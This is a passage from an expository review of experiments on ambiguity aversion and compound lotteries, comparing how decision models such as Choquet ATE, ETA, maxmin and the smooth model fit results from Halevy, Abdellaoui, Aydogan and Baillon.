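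He then checked the groups against prices he hadn't used to form them, those for urn 2, the unknown urn. In Segal's group, people who marked urn 3 down further relative to urn 4 also tended to mark urn 2 down further. In the two-stage expected-utility group, the people who marked urn 2 down further were those who disliked urn 4 relative to urn 3. Each model predicts the relationship found in its group.

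Of the 23 subjects who priced urns 1, 3 and 4 exactly equally, 22 also gave the unknown urn the same price. The other was the only one of the 142 subjects who reduced compound lotteries but valued the unknown urn differently.

Choquet ATE predicts that lone pattern for an ambiguity-averse bettor, if the odds of urns 3 and 4 count as known. Maxmin and the smooth model in their usual form predict it too. Halevy's results therefore favour models that evaluate in stages even when all the odds are known. But they don't rule out ATE, because a bettor might treat urn 3 as offering a 45% chance of winning and then evaluate that chance. Such a bettor would violate risk conformity for compound odds but would still aggregate first.

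Errors in the prices may also exaggerate the link. Both tests compare other urns with urn 1, so a subject who misprices urn 1 by a few cents fails both. Also, 17 subjects named exactly half the prize for every urn, which may only be a natural number to pick. The link remained statistically significant when Halevy left these subjects out.

### Reducing compound odds but avoiding ambiguity

Later experiments found more people who treat compound risk and ambiguity differently. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated the comparison with 115 students in Paris, a €50 prize and urns of two balls. They added a third compound lottery that imitated the way they had filled the ambiguous urn.

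| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced compound lotteries | 23 of 142 | 17 of 115 |
| Of these, not neutral to ambiguity | 1 | 4 |
| Neutral to ambiguity | 28 of 142 | 30 of 115 |
| Of these, did not reduce | 6 | 17 |

Four people reduced compound lotteries but weren't neutral to ambiguity. All four were averse to it, and all four were advanced engineering students at an elite school. They may have been better at multiplying probabilities, but that skill didn't make them indifferent to unknown odds. The group is small, but choices like theirs fit Choquet ATE with risk conformity, and they fit maxmin and the smooth model equally well.

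In a separate study of 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues varied the chance of winning. On average, students valued a compound lottery €0.36 below the equivalent simple one when the chance was 1/12, €1.20 below when it was 1/2, and €2.23 below when it was 11/12. This pattern resembles the insensitivity to likelihood that source theory describes for unknown odds. A Choquet bettor could produce it by treating compound odds as a separate source, with matching probabilities that rise too slowly as the chance of winning increases.

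People's tendency to reduce compound lotteries also seems to depend on whether the first-stage probabilities are objective or subjective. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) found that most of their subjects, students and policy makers, reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were objective and simple enough, but most did not when the first-stage probabilities were subjective. Most subjects were also not neutral to ambiguity.

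### Three layers of uncertainty

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, separated the dislike of two-stage bets from the dislike of unknown odds. Their 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan bet €20 on the colour of a card from one of several decks. Some decks had two possible compositions, such as 25% or 75% black cards, and the students knew one of three things about them:

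- *Compound risk*: the two compositions were equally likely.
- *Model ambiguity*: one of the two was correct, with unknown probabilities.
- *Model misspecification*: one of the two was correct with a probability of at least one half, but the deck might have some other composition.

The students would give up an average of €0.84 to face compound risk instead of model ambiguity, and another €0.53 to avoid misspecification. All three decks involve two stages, so a general dislike of compound lotteries cannot explain these differences.

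Aydogan and colleagues also classified the students individually. About 41% reacted to both the stages and the layers, 31% reduced compound risk but reacted to unknown odds, 20% behaved as expected utility predicts, and 8% reacted only to the stages. Halevy found the 31% group's pattern in one person out of 142.

Differences in how the experiments measured value may explain part of this contrast. The sure amounts in the Milan experiment mostly rose in steps of €2, a tenth of the prize, so two bets could get the same value even if a student slightly preferred one. Halevy's subjects could price a $2 bet to the cent, which makes exact ties much rarer.

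Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 professionals, mostly trained in mathematics and actuarial science, at an actuaries' congress in Berlin. Only 17% reacted to the two-stage presentation, compared with 49% of the students. Yet the professionals were willing to give up about 13% of the expected payment to avoid model ambiguity and misspecification together, slightly more than the students' 10.5%. Skill with compound odds therefore seems to remove much of the reaction to stages but not the reaction to unknown odds.

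In an online version, 740 students each saw a simple risk, a fully unknown deck, and just one of the three kinds of two-stage deck: compound risk, model ambiguity or misspecification. The differences remained, so they don't depend on people comparing the three kinds directly.

Every bet in these experiments paid one prize or nothing, so each valuation also fits ATE. But misspecification makes it harder to literally evaluate first, because the bettor has no complete list of compositions to work through. An ATE bettor can lower the chance of winning used to value the bet. An ETA bettor can consider every conceivable composition and penalize the implausible ones, as in the variational model that Aydogan and colleagues discuss.

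### Do people prefer urns with fewer compositions?

An urn with 100 balls of two unknown colours has 101 possible compositions, while an urn with two balls has three. If people worked through every composition and disliked the effort, they should prefer small urns.

In *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023) combined their own experiment with earlier data and found that people tend to prefer larger ambiguous urns to smaller ones. The exception is an urn with a single ball.

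The smooth model with equal weights explains the general tendency. If φ is the square root, a risk-neutral bettor values a $1 bet at 25 cents with one ball in the urn, 32 cents with two and 42 cents with ten, because larger urns have more compositions near an even mix. An α-maxmin bettor who considers every composition values the bet the same at any urn size, because the extreme compositions are always all red and all black.

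Neither model explains the appeal of the one-ball urn. It is the most ambiguous urn by the smooth model's standard, but also the simplest, because it has only two possible compositions and knowing the composition tells you which colour will be drawn. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude conclude that people react to both ambiguity and complexity. They reached the same conclusion from data that Chew, Miao and Zhong published in 2017 on partial ambiguity, where people know something about the possible compositions.

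An aversion to complexity doesn't show which order people follow. It might suggest that they think about compositions one at a time, as in ETA, but people who aggregate first could also find it harder to settle on a chance when there are more possibilities to consider.

### Does random payment hide ambiguity aversion?

In many experiments, people answer several questions and are paid for one chosen at random. That random choice can give people who dislike ambiguity a way to remove it, as in Raiffa's coin toss. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people do this.

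Subjects saw a bag with one red and one blue chip, and another with two chips in an unknown mix. A correct bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one. In the control group, 84 people picked a colour and then a bag, and that single choice determined their payment. Half of them chose the known bag, giving up a possible extra 20 cents to avoid ambiguity.

Other subjects chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, knowing that a die would select one of the two bets. Choosing the unknown bag both times gives an even chance of €10.20, whichever chip comes out, compared with an even chance of €10 from choosing the known bag both times.

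| | Chose the known bag for both colours |
|---|---|
| Die rolled before the choices and the draw | 28.7% |
| Die rolled after the choices and the draw | 25.3% |

Both figures are well below the control group's 50%. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined the two bets and used the die as a hedge, while the other half considered each bet separately.

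The subjects do not seem to have guessed at random. Random guessing would also produce 50% in the control group and 25% in the others, but it would make all four combinations of bags equally common, and 72 of the 174 subjects chose the unknown bag twice while only 15 chose it for red and the known bag for blue. Two further groups answered six questions each, and most of those who did not show strict aversion were neutral or only weakly averse. The die therefore seems to have hidden their aversion without making them seek ambiguity.

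The people who hedged reasoned as though the chip came first and the die second, even when the die had already been rolled. This fits both ETA and Bommier's version of ATE, since in both the hedge gives a better distribution under every composition. It doesn't fit Monet and Vergopoulos's coin-first model, in which the bettor starts from the die. But people who chose the known bag twice could be using that model, because it leads to the same choices as considering each bet separately.

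In a smaller follow-up, Baillon and colleagues sometimes filled the unknown bag only after the randomisation. Some recent theories imply that the hedge should then fail, because an unfavourable mix could follow any roll of the die. The share of strictly averse subjects was still 11 percentage points lower than without random payment, but the pandemic cut the study short and the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.093).

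This makes ambiguity aversion harder to measure, especially when the same person bets on both colours of one urn. Halevy's four-urn experiment avoided the problem by paying for every bet. Abdellaoui and colleagues paid for one random choice, but they offered each person bets on only one colour of the ambiguous urn, so no one could hedge completely.

### Evidence about the steps themselves

These experiments use prices and choices to infer which order people follow. They do not use response times, records of what people look at, or people's own explanations.

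Teaching people one of the steps comes somewhat closer to showing which order they follow. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Halevy in which 20% to 30% of subjects still reacted to ambiguity after he had taught them to reduce compound lotteries. Difficulty with multiplying probabilities can't fully explain these subjects' reactions.

An experiment could test the order more directly by hiding the prize until people ask to see it. A Choquet ATE bettor can decide the chance of blue before knowing what blue pays, while an ETA bettor needs to know the prize before valuing the bet under any composition. Response times could also help, because a larger urn should slow a bettor who values every composition separately but not one who reuses a stored chance. But a fast answer would not prove that someone aggregates first, since a maxmin bettor with expected utility needs only two evaluations.
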